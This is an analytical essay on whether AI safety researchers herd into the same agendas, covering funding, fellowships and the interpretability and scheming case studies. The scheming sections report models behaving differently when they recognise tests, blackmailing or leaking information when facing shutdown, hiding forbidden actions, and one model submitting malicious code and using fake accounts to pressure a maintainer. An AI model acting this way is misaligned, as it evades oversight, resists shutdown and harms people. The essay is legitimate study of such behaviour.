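
Researchers can end up on the same agenda because the same organisation pays them, even if they have never heard of each other. Most private grants for AI safety come from Coefficient Giving, so if its staff favour an agenda, many people will probably work on it.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

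The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, compares the main private funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and it counts some money twice because funders sometimes give through each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
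| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| All others | About $30 million | 5% | About $50 million | 3% |

The concentration index for these funders falls from about 0.55 to about 0.38, which is equivalent to going from 1.8 equal-sized funders to 2.6. By the same measure, private funding is much more concentrated than the research.

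A funder that gives more money doesn't necessarily make more of the funding decisions, though. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers make their own choices, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, so it made more grants with less than 2 percent as much money.

A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This may make its decisions more independent of each other, since fewer of them depend on the same senior staff. But Coefficient has also started making much larger grants. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That one grant equals almost half of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

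The funders may also gain and lose money together. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but that is only about a fifth of Coefficient's total giving across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily exposed to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, even funders with very different views might all cut their grants at the same time.

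Governments also fund AI safety. A hand-built dataset from 2026 lists $339 million from government bodies, including about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. Its compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may have been true then, but in August 2026 Coefficient committed more than all the government money in the dataset. Some of the government figures are also multi-year budgets, such as Canada's $36.5 million over five years.

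Company spending is the hardest to estimate because companies pay their safety teams from internal budgets. Arb Research counted 500 or more people, mostly at AI companies, who work on adjusting models during training. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing, that agenda costs at least $250 million a year. The true cost could be much higher or lower, but company budgets are too large to ignore.

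### Why grants and papers don't match

If grants determined what people work on, the agendas with the most money should usually have the most papers. The 2026 dataset was partly an attempt to check this. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, with a source and a confidence rating for each, then used keyword searches to count preprints on 23 agendas.

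The 79 grants in the dataset total $764 million, and funding by topic matches paper counts poorly. Interpretability received only about $1 million but had 37 times as many papers as expected from the field's average number of papers per dollar. Governance had the opposite pattern, with funding rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, faster than its publications.

The interpretability figure of about $1 million can't be the full cost of the research, so it doesn't show that money has little influence. The compiler's searches found about 1,200 interpretability preprints from 2020 to 2025. Spread across those papers, the money comes to about $850 each, which wouldn't pay most researchers for a week.

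Most of the money for interpretability must have come from somewhere else. When Anthropic pays an interpretability researcher or a university pays a professor, no grant appears in any database. The compiler also filed $326 million of grants under fieldbuilding, and some of the people trained with that money will have gone into interpretability.

The grant records also leave out investments. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million, which the compiler kept separate because investors expect a return. Adding that sum to interpretability's grants would turn its 37-fold surplus of papers relative to funding into a small deficit, so the gap mostly reflects funding missing from the grant records.

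The compiler acknowledges other weaknesses in the dataset. The number of events recorded for a year depends partly on how carefully the compiler searched that year, and recent years got more attention. Keyword searches also miss work from before a term became common, so agent foundations barely appears before 2024 even though people had worked on it for years. The compiler's explanations of why agendas rose or fell are interpretations that the data can't confirm.

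Evaluations are the clearest case of money arriving suddenly. The dataset has almost no grants for them before 2024 and about $97 million since, more than two thirds of it from Canada, Australia and the European Union. These governments wanted to know what AI models could do and paid researchers to find out. Researchers who took the money weren't necessarily herding. The governments might have been, since they set up their programmes soon after Britain and the United States founded safety institutes in 2023, but each may also have been responding independently to the recent release of ChatGPT.

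Acknowledgements offer another way to trace funding. In the count of 2,328 safety papers at three conferences, only 120, or about 5 percent, credited the dominant private funder, Coefficient, under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Ten credited the Long-Term Future Fund and eight the Future of Life Institute. The search covered only the first part of each acknowledgements section, but even if it missed half the credits to Open Philanthropy, the share would be about 10 percent.

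Direct grants therefore can't explain why most of these authors chose their topics, but indirect support is harder to rule out. MATS, a training programme that depends on funders like Coefficient, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation. Its fellows may thank their mentors without mentioning who paid for the programme.

### Following money and following peers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on models that anyone can download, and lists directions that the company finds promising. One is training models to better defend computer systems without making them better at attacking such systems. Suppose 30 researchers drop their current work and apply with projects on that topic. They have clustered, but they have not herded if each would have applied regardless of what the others did.

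We could tell the two kinds of response apart if the money and the peers moved separately:

| What happens | Someone who follows money | Someone who follows peers |
|---|---|---|
| A new grant appears, but colleagues stay where they are | Moves | Stays |
| Colleagues move, but there is no new money | Stays | Moves |

Money, jobs and training usually draw researchers to the same agendas. A large grant brings new colleagues to an agenda and is also evidence that a funder examined the agenda and liked it. A researcher who joins after the grant may want the money or the colleagues, or may trust the funder's judgement.

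An applicant trying to please a funder may hide what she knows, for example by proposing to extend a method that she has privately found doesn't work. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that job and funding incentives in AI safety are biased against ambitious research. That is one researcher's impression, and it would be stronger evidence if we knew which projects people had given up to get funded.

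Funding can also spread researchers across more agendas. A funder sees many proposals at once, so it may notice that nobody is working on something important. Coefficient says it tries to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. It recently gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few mathematicians were already working on AI safety, so few others would have joined by following their peers.

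Funders can follow each other too. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for philanthropists, helps them split the cost of projects and "defer to grant evaluators" who check applications. This saves a lot of effort, and donors keep control of their own money. But if five donors rely on the same evaluator, their support reflects one person's judgment, and someone who sees five names on the list of supporters may think the project has passed five separate reviews.

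Forecasts can also affect research through funders. Coefficient says it is making grants faster partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The head of its AI safety grantmaking has also moved to shorter timelines, mostly because of progress in AI and AI companies' revenue. If forecasters share a mistake about timelines, it could now influence how a billion dollars is spent, even if researchers never look at the forecasts. Coefficient partly limits this risk by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while other teams hedge across different timelines.

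### Mentors and employers

Many people enter the field through fellowships, where they work on a project under a mentor for a few months. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists programmes that accept people from outside the usual academic and company routes. Most of these programmes don't require a doctorate. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS fellowship have grown about 20-fold in three years and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

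With so many applicants, mentors largely determine what newcomers work on. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and mentors offer 40 of those places in interpretability. If all the places fill, 40 percent of the fellows will work on interpretability, even if only 20 percent of applicants would most like to. Many applicants who prefer other topics may happily accept an interpretability project because they care more about getting in than about the topic.

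For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams of four fellowships, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled them by theme. Garg describes the projects as the field's bets on what its next researchers should learn. Garg had also spent months applying for such positions, mostly unsuccessfully, which meant reading many mentors' pages. Applicants who do this learn what senior researchers want long before they have tested any of it themselves.

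Mentors usually offer projects in the areas they know best, which is sensible because they would supervise other work badly. But this makes the field slow to change. If today's fellows become mentors in three years, the agendas that were popular when their own mentors trained will still have more training places, even if nobody has copied anyone and the evidence has changed. Herding sustained by training will therefore take years to disperse, whereas herding sustained by beliefs can end very quickly.

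Employers add to this by hiring people they know. Alex Altair, who recently chose researchers for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he would have to vet a stranger. This preference is understandable in a field where good work is hard to recognise. But it means newcomers benefit from working near people who hire, and those people are more likely to be on the large agendas.

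Access to advanced models, which outside researchers mostly lack, gives people at AI companies another reason to choose similar projects. The advantage may be smaller than outsiders believe, since some company employees told the publication Transformer that they have little more access than academics do. If researchers join companies because everyone says such access is essential, that belief could itself be an example of herding.

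Publication review may also influence what researchers work on. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because they didn't want to spend months on work they couldn't publish. He is one anonymous source describing one company, but the incentive is plausible.

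If he is right, researchers at the same company may avoid the same topics without paying attention to each other. They may also work on more topics than they publish on. Someone who studies only publications could then mistake a company's caution for agreement among its researchers.

### The collapse of FTX as an experiment

One way to separate the effect of money from the effect of peers is to see what happens when some agendas lose funding for reasons unrelated to their quality. Something close to this happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had pledged about $160 million across its causes earlier that year. It had given about $19 million to named AI safety projects, and perhaps $32 million altogether. After the collapse, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money.

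A researcher could compare agendas that depended heavily on FTX with similar ones that didn't. In this invented example, two agendas were equally popular before the collapse:

| Agenda | Newcomers in the year before | Newcomers in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| A, which lost a third of its grants | 50 | 40 |
| B, which lost none | 50 | 70 |

If A would otherwise have grown as much as B, the collapse reduced A's newcomers by 30, not ten. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another.

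Those 30 missing newcomers may have chosen work that had funding. To look for herding, the researcher would then study people on agenda A who had secure salaries and had never received money from FTX. Suppose 12 percent of them left the agenda within a year, compared with 5 percent of similar people on agenda B. Lost salaries can't explain the difference of seven percentage points, so it may come from watching colleagues leave.

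Even then, the departures might not be herding. The people who left may have lost collaborators they needed, or may have expected their own funders to cut back next. Asking them would help, as would checking whether people who had no joint projects with FTX grantees also left.

Nobody seems to have done this study, and it would be difficult. FTX's named grants went to few organisations, and Redwood Research alone received $6.6 million, about a third of the total. Other funders also replaced some of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its giving from $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, which could hide much of the effect. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. Agendas that suited chat models would have grown afterwards regardless of who funded them, so the study would need agendas A and B to suit chat models equally well.

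A crash in AI companies would be a larger shock than FTX's collapse, but it would make the effect of funding on research agendas harder to isolate. FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI, so its failure gave researchers no reason to think differently about interpretability or timelines. If Anthropic lost 80 percent of its value, people would probably also conclude that AI was progressing more slowly than they had thought. They might then change agendas because of the lost money, their new view of AI progress or each other's choices, all within the same few months.

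### When a leading scientist dies

Another way to look for the influence of prominent people is to see what happens after they die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used the wording and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

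After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, though that increase could be due to chance. Both effects grew over time, and within five years the extra papers by other scientists had made up for the collaborators' decline.

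The new papers came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its main questions but relied more on ideas from elsewhere and cited the star's work less. They were also unusually good, judging by citations. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number of little-cited papers didn't increase.

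Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders more likely stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous person than because stars used their power over money and journals to keep them out. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on government funding panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Consistent with their explanation, more outsiders entered after the deaths of the most accomplished stars. Fewer entered when the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group or had influence over funding and publication. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways.

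The study is good evidence that prominent scientists affect what others work on. It shows people avoiding a leader's subfield rather than crowding into it, so it is not direct evidence of herding. But outsiders with something useful to contribute apparently held it back while the leader was alive, which resembles the loss of private signals in the herding models.

We could adapt the design to AI safety by studying prominent researchers who leave an agenda. Deaths are rare in a young field, but people often change jobs. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center and later went to work on AI safety for the US government. A researcher could check whether his former collaborators then published less on the agendas he had led, and whether people he had never worked with published more.

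Researchers usually choose to leave an agenda, so their departure can be evidence about its prospects in a way that a biologist's death is not evidence about her theories. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024, others could reasonably infer that its people no longer expected the research to succeed in time. If others left agent foundations afterwards, they may just have been learning from well-informed colleagues. The best test cases would be departures for reasons unrelated to the agenda, such as illness or family.

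There would also be far fewer cases. With 12 departures instead of 452, and all else equal, the standard error would be about six times as large, or about 18 percentage points. That is too large to distinguish an 8.6 percent increase from chance.

Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields with different patterns of collaboration. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 academics, and most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields. In AI safety, the same few people may lead an agenda, advise its main funder and train its newcomers. If so, control over money and jobs could matter more than it did in biology. Outsiders might also be slower to enter, given the close-knit networks described earlier. But someone can post an alignment idea online in an afternoon, without a laboratory or a government grant, which should make it easier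 to challenge a leader.

### Asking the same AI for advice

Many researchers now use the same few AI assistants to write code, run experiments and discuss ideas. This could lead them to make similar choices, partly because assistants speed up some kinds of work more than others. Suppose an experiment on a language model and a piece of mathematical theory each used to take four weeks, and an assistant reduces the experiment to one week but the theory only to three. Researchers who use that assistant and were undecided between the two will probably all choose the experiment. They would be responding to the same tool, and their choice may well be sensible.

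Advice from AI assistants could also draw researchers to the same agendas. If researchers ask an assistant which problems look promising, they may all get much the same answer. The assistant has learned partly from published papers, so it might recommend agendas that are already popular, and the resulting papers could then lead later assistants to favour the same agendas. The effect would be like having a single adviser for the whole field. Some people in the field worry about an information cascade centred on an AI model, but in a cascade people follow choices they can observe, and users of an assistant may not know what anyone else chose.

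There is very little evidence that AI models are leading people to the same forecasts. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced people's forecasts on Metaculus. The comments that Chen collected for a summit on AI safety strategy include one small example. A commenter reported asking Claude, Anthropic's model, how likely AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years, and getting an estimate of 10 percent. If every funder at the summit had asked Claude, they might all have planned for the same number. But the commenter added that they would have guessed higher, if anything, so at least one person consulted the model and kept their own opinion.

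A simple experiment could provide better evidence on whether AI assistants draw researchers to the same projects. Researchers planning their next project could first write down their ideas and how promising they think each one is. A random half would then discuss their ideas with an assistant, while the other half would spend the same time thinking alone. If the group that used the assistant made more similar final choices, the assistant would probably be the reason. Giving some of that group a different company's model would show whether the effect depends on everyone using the same one.

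## Were the rushes into interpretability and scheming research herding?

Critics have accused AI safety researchers of crowding into mechanistic interpretability and the study of scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals. The accusation is easier to check for interpretability, because two leading teams have since changed direction and published their reasons.

### Interpretability grew with the field

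Keyword searches for mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods return about 34 preprints from 2020 and 657 from 2025. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in September 2025, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But AI safety as a whole was growing just as quickly.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | All AI safety preprints | Interpretability as a share |
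|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The shares are rough because the two counts come from separate searches, but interpretability's share of the field seems to have fallen until 2024 and risen only in 2025. If it had stayed at its 2024 level, there would have been about 450 interpretability preprints in 2025 instead of 657. So only about 200 need an explanation specific to interpretability, and some of those probably criticise its methods.

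### Leaders, grantmakers and free pizza

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributes the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

The claim about grantmakers is hard to reconcile with the funding records, which show very little grant money for interpretability. The claim about Anthropic is more plausible. The company employs many interpretability researchers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in April 2025 asking for more such work, and it helped organise a meeting that August on the field's next five years. But people who take a job on an agenda their employer likes are engaged in reputational herding only if they privately doubt the agenda and joined it to please the company's leaders.

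Hendrycks also criticizes interpretability research itself. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with Laura Hiscott, argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the agenda has a flawed foundation. If that is right, interpretability researchers made a mistake, but they could have made it independently of one another.

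Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described more ordinary incentives in a 2024 paper. They say the demand for advisers pushed some academics who study language processing to embrace mechanistic interpretability. Transformer quotes their explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

These benefits come mostly from doing what others are doing. A professor who adopts the popular label gets students and grants, and she may still believe everything she publishes. She may also have been studying the insides of language models already and only started calling it mechanistic interpretability, which raises the keyword count even though her research hasn't changed. One could check how much of the growth is relabelling by comparing what these academics worked on before and after they adopted the term.

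Other academics complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" existing methods. That is a sign of a closed network, where a researcher is less likely to meet someone who has already tried her idea.

### The case its researchers made

Interpretability researchers had reasons of their own, including the value of understanding how models work. Wiblin points out that nobody can tell which models, if any, people should trust with serious authority, such as control of military equipment. Amodei adds that interpretability could help explain decisions where the law requires it, reveal what scientific models have learned about DNA and proteins, and help us judge whether AI systems are sentient.

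Interpretability also had early results. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how researchers used small AIs to find meaningful combinations of neurons in an artificially simple 512-neuron network, including one that represented "God". People were excited, and it was natural to hope that the same method would work on larger models.

The method they used, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each of which should ideally stand for one concept. Google DeepMind's team took it up because it might make any part of a model's activity readable, which would make much other interpretability work far easier. Several teams could sensibly have made the same bet at once because the possible benefit was so large.

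### How the retreat happened

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. Some of these prompts used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

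The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity directly. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

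Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder could have been working as intended in this test, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. They found their result "disheartening", but it wasn't enough by itself to make them change course. They were also influenced by three other projects, which had found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at probing, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour.

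Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who were on the DeepMind team, also co-wrote the probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Any blind spot they shared about what makes a fair test could have affected both studies.

The DeepMind team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It didn't abandon them, because they had been useful for finding unexpected problems in a dataset.

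In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had given up seeking a complete account of how networks work and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. The team admitted that in 2024 it had measured its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity from a few features, without knowing what score would be good enough. It could therefore improve the score for months without learning whether the method was useful. Relying on such a measure can keep a whole field working on one method even if nobody is copying anyone.

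An Anthropic result helped change the team's mind. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour reappeared about 8 percent of the time. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda named this as one of the cases that influenced him.

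Anthropic's interpretability team announced its change of direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had shifted from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help safety within 18 months. It did so partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Another reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from the reasoning they can read. AI systems have also attacked real people and computer systems, and someone has to investigate why.

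The team also had a new tool that worked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) described how to train one model to put another model's internal activity into words. A third model tries to reconstruct the activity from the words alone, and the better it does, the more information the words must contain. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author of the earlier study that found sparse autoencoders disappointing, helped build this alternative.

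### What each explanation predicts

Google DeepMind and Anthropic made similar changes about a year apart. A fragile information cascade, reputational herding and ordinary learning would each lead us to expect something different.

| Explanation | Timing | Who moves first | Reasons they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile cascade | A little bad news sends many people elsewhere quickly | People who have just seen the news, whatever their standing | They had trusted the choices of others and knew little themselves |
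| Reputational herding | Private doubts build up for a long time, then many leave soon after a respected person does | Someone whose standing is secure | Respectable ones, which appear in public only once it is safe |
| Ordinary learning | People move as results arrive, and at different times if they have different evidence | Those who ran the tests | Specific results that others can check |

The timing counts against a simple cascade. Bad news arrived in February and March 2025, but Amodei called for more interpretability a month later, and the number of preprints rose 2.6-fold that year. By Lindsey's account, Anthropic's team began to shift around the end of 2025, about nine months after DeepMind's first announcement. If most people had been working on interpretability only because others were, we would expect them to have left faster.

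This evidence has some gaps. A 2025 preprint may report work begun in 2024, and Lindsey announced the change only after most of it had happened. Also, neither team left interpretability. They stopped seeking complete explanations of networks but kept the same people and many of the same skills, so a cascade that brought people into the broader agenda could still be intact.

DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott write this in the version of their article on AI Frontiers' website, but in the newsletter version they write that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought that a leading team was leaving the whole agenda. People who follow others' choices are especially vulnerable to mistakes like this, because they don't have the results to check against.

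Knowing who moved first doesn't help much to tell whether learning or concern for reputation drove the shift. Nanda's team ran the tests, so it would have moved early if researchers were simply learning from evidence. But Wiblin calls Nanda one of the founding figures of the field, so Nanda could also more safely express doubts that might have lost a junior researcher a job. A better test would be someone who had the evidence without the standing, such as a junior researcher who published a negative result without a famous co-author.

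The public reasons fit ordinary learning well, because they are specific and other people have since found similar problems. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9 percent of those features. The two teams also reacted to some of the same news about AI. Both wrote that newer models behave in more worrying ways, which gives interpretability researchers more urgent things to investigate.

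But researchers who left for a good reason may have wanted to leave earlier. Astral Codex Ten writes that by 2024–2025 everyone in the field was "confused and miserable". If many researchers felt that way in 2024 and kept publishing as if the work were going well, they were hiding private signals. This is one commentator's summary, though, written afterwards, and a miserable researcher may still think her agenda is the best one available.

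The scarcity of early criticism is more suspicious. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. A year later, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that the number of negative results was growing. We would expect this if researchers had been withholding bad results until someone respected published one, like the New England banks that recognised their losses together.

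Other teams may also have had few negative results because they stopped when their results looked promising. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the researchers behind the February study, reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly tricked them at first. The advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong simpler method to compare against, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win!" Teams that stopped before making such a comparison would have been too hopeful, but not dishonest about their beliefs.

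We could tell these explanations apart if we knew when people ran their experiments. If several teams already had strong negative results in early 2024 and published them only after March 2025, that would be good evidence of reputational herding. If they ran the comparisons only after seeing how DeepMind and Kantamneni's team had done them, they were probably learning. An anonymous 2024 survey of how promising people found sparse autoencoders would also help.

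On the available record, ordinary learning explains the retreat best and a simple cascade explains it worst. Concern for reputation may have delayed the bad news, but it seems unlikely to have decided the outcome, because Anthropic's team gave up on the complete account that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly hoped for when he wrote of an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But Amodei may have agreed with the change by the time his team made it.

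### Herding on an interpretation

Researchers can follow one another in how they interpret evidence as well as in which topics they choose, and they can do either without the other. Someone who chose her topic independently might still accept a standard interpretation that she has never checked.

Interpretability has a possible example of herding. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took it as evidence for superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same neurons. If that is right, looking at individual neurons is mostly hopeless, and researchers first have to separate what the neurons store, using something like a sparse autoencoder.

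In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the field, himself included, misread this evidence. He now thinks nothing in the network uses the car information supposedly hidden in the dog neurons. The circuit he and Olah showed is the only one of its kind he ever saw, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

Another example is a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

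If he is right, a very large body of work relied partly on one circuit. But people also had other evidence, so this is not a clear case of an information cascade. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored how well they could explain individual neurons in a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. With better tools and a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function, though the figure depends on what counts as one function.

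Researchers who looked at neurons in 2023 would therefore have found them baffling even if they had never heard of superposition. Their tools could have misled them all in the same way, without any herding. Those who accepted the theory because Olah and Cammarata did, and never looked for a second circuit, were deferring. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers fell into each group. Cammarata says the evidence convinced him as well, so he at least wasn't hiding any doubts.

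This shows how an interpretation can determine what a field works on. Suppose a hundred researchers accept superposition and each thinks carefully about what to do next. Most may well choose sparse autoencoders, each for sensible reasons but all starting from that same assumption. An observer might wrongly conclude that they were copying each other's choice of method.

Cammarata's essay could now attract a following in the same way. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and another the most important AI paper of the year. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the field's prospects.

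But other researchers have disagreed in public. Jacob Hilton wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch. But Potts also wrote, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), that success stories were multiplying fast and that interpretability researchers were used to scepticism and dismissal from others. Because of that dismissal, working on interpretability did not improve a researcher's reputation with everyone, which makes reputation a weaker explanation for the rush.

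### Chimpanzees and scheming

The main criticism of scheming research concerns how its results are interpreted. A 2025 paper discussed in the publication Transformer compares the agenda with attempts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace first thought a chimpanzee called Nim was combining signs into sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

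The paper argues that people who study scheming could make similar mistakes by crediting models with human motives and relying too much on striking anecdotes. It says most claims of "rogue" behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community, many of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. It therefore warns of "researcher bias and 'groupthink'".

Researchers did have anecdotes to interpret. In December 2024, the non-profit Apollo Research reported scheming in five of the six frontier models it tested. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people or leaked information in tests where they faced being shut down. The tests were artificial, and a model that blackmails someone in one of them may be trying to survive, acting out the story it was given, or misunderstanding its instructions.

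The fact that papers on scheming share many authors is weak evidence of groupthink, since the people who worry about scheming are the most likely to study it together. But if they start with the same view, they will also tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour the same way.

Suppose a transcript is twice as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. A worried researcher who started at 50 percent should become 67 percent confident that the model is scheming, while a sceptic who started at 10 percent should become 18 percent confident. If ten such worried researchers study the transcript separately, all ten will conclude that the model is probably scheming. Most of that agreement comes from who chose to study the question, but a reader may mistake it for ten independent confirmations.

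The comparison with apes is still useful, because Terrace's problem didn't depend on herding. He misread Nim until he checked the tapes, and a community in which everyone hopes or fears the same thing has fewer people who will insist on checking. The journalist Sigal Samuel explained in Vox that the critics behind the comparison want more rigorous research because they take scheming seriously.

Some researchers test their interpretations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists as open questions whether a model's deception is malicious and whether self-preservation drives blackmail. In its work on models that resist being shut down, the team looked for the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the model from acting deceptively. If clarifying a confusing instruction stops the deception, the model was probably confused, but if the deception continues, a hidden goal becomes more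 plausible.

Later findings suggest that people who chose to study deceptive models a few years earlier were working on a real problem, whether or not they had followed each other into it. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real targets and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

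It is less clear that their interpretation was right. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) gives evidence against one innocent explanation for the July incident, that the model thought everything was part of an exercise. It reports that, in replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. This doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own, since it may have been using forbidden means to do the task it was given.

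Good behaviour is just as easy to misread. A researcher who saw only Claude Sonnet 4.5's original test results might have concluded that it was perfectly safe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The 8 percent figure for Sonnet should be read with caution too, because subtracting a pattern from a model's activity may have side effects unrelated to recognising a test. Researchers who all expect scheming, or all doubt it, might therefore be too quick to accept whichever result fits their view, whether 8 percent or zero.

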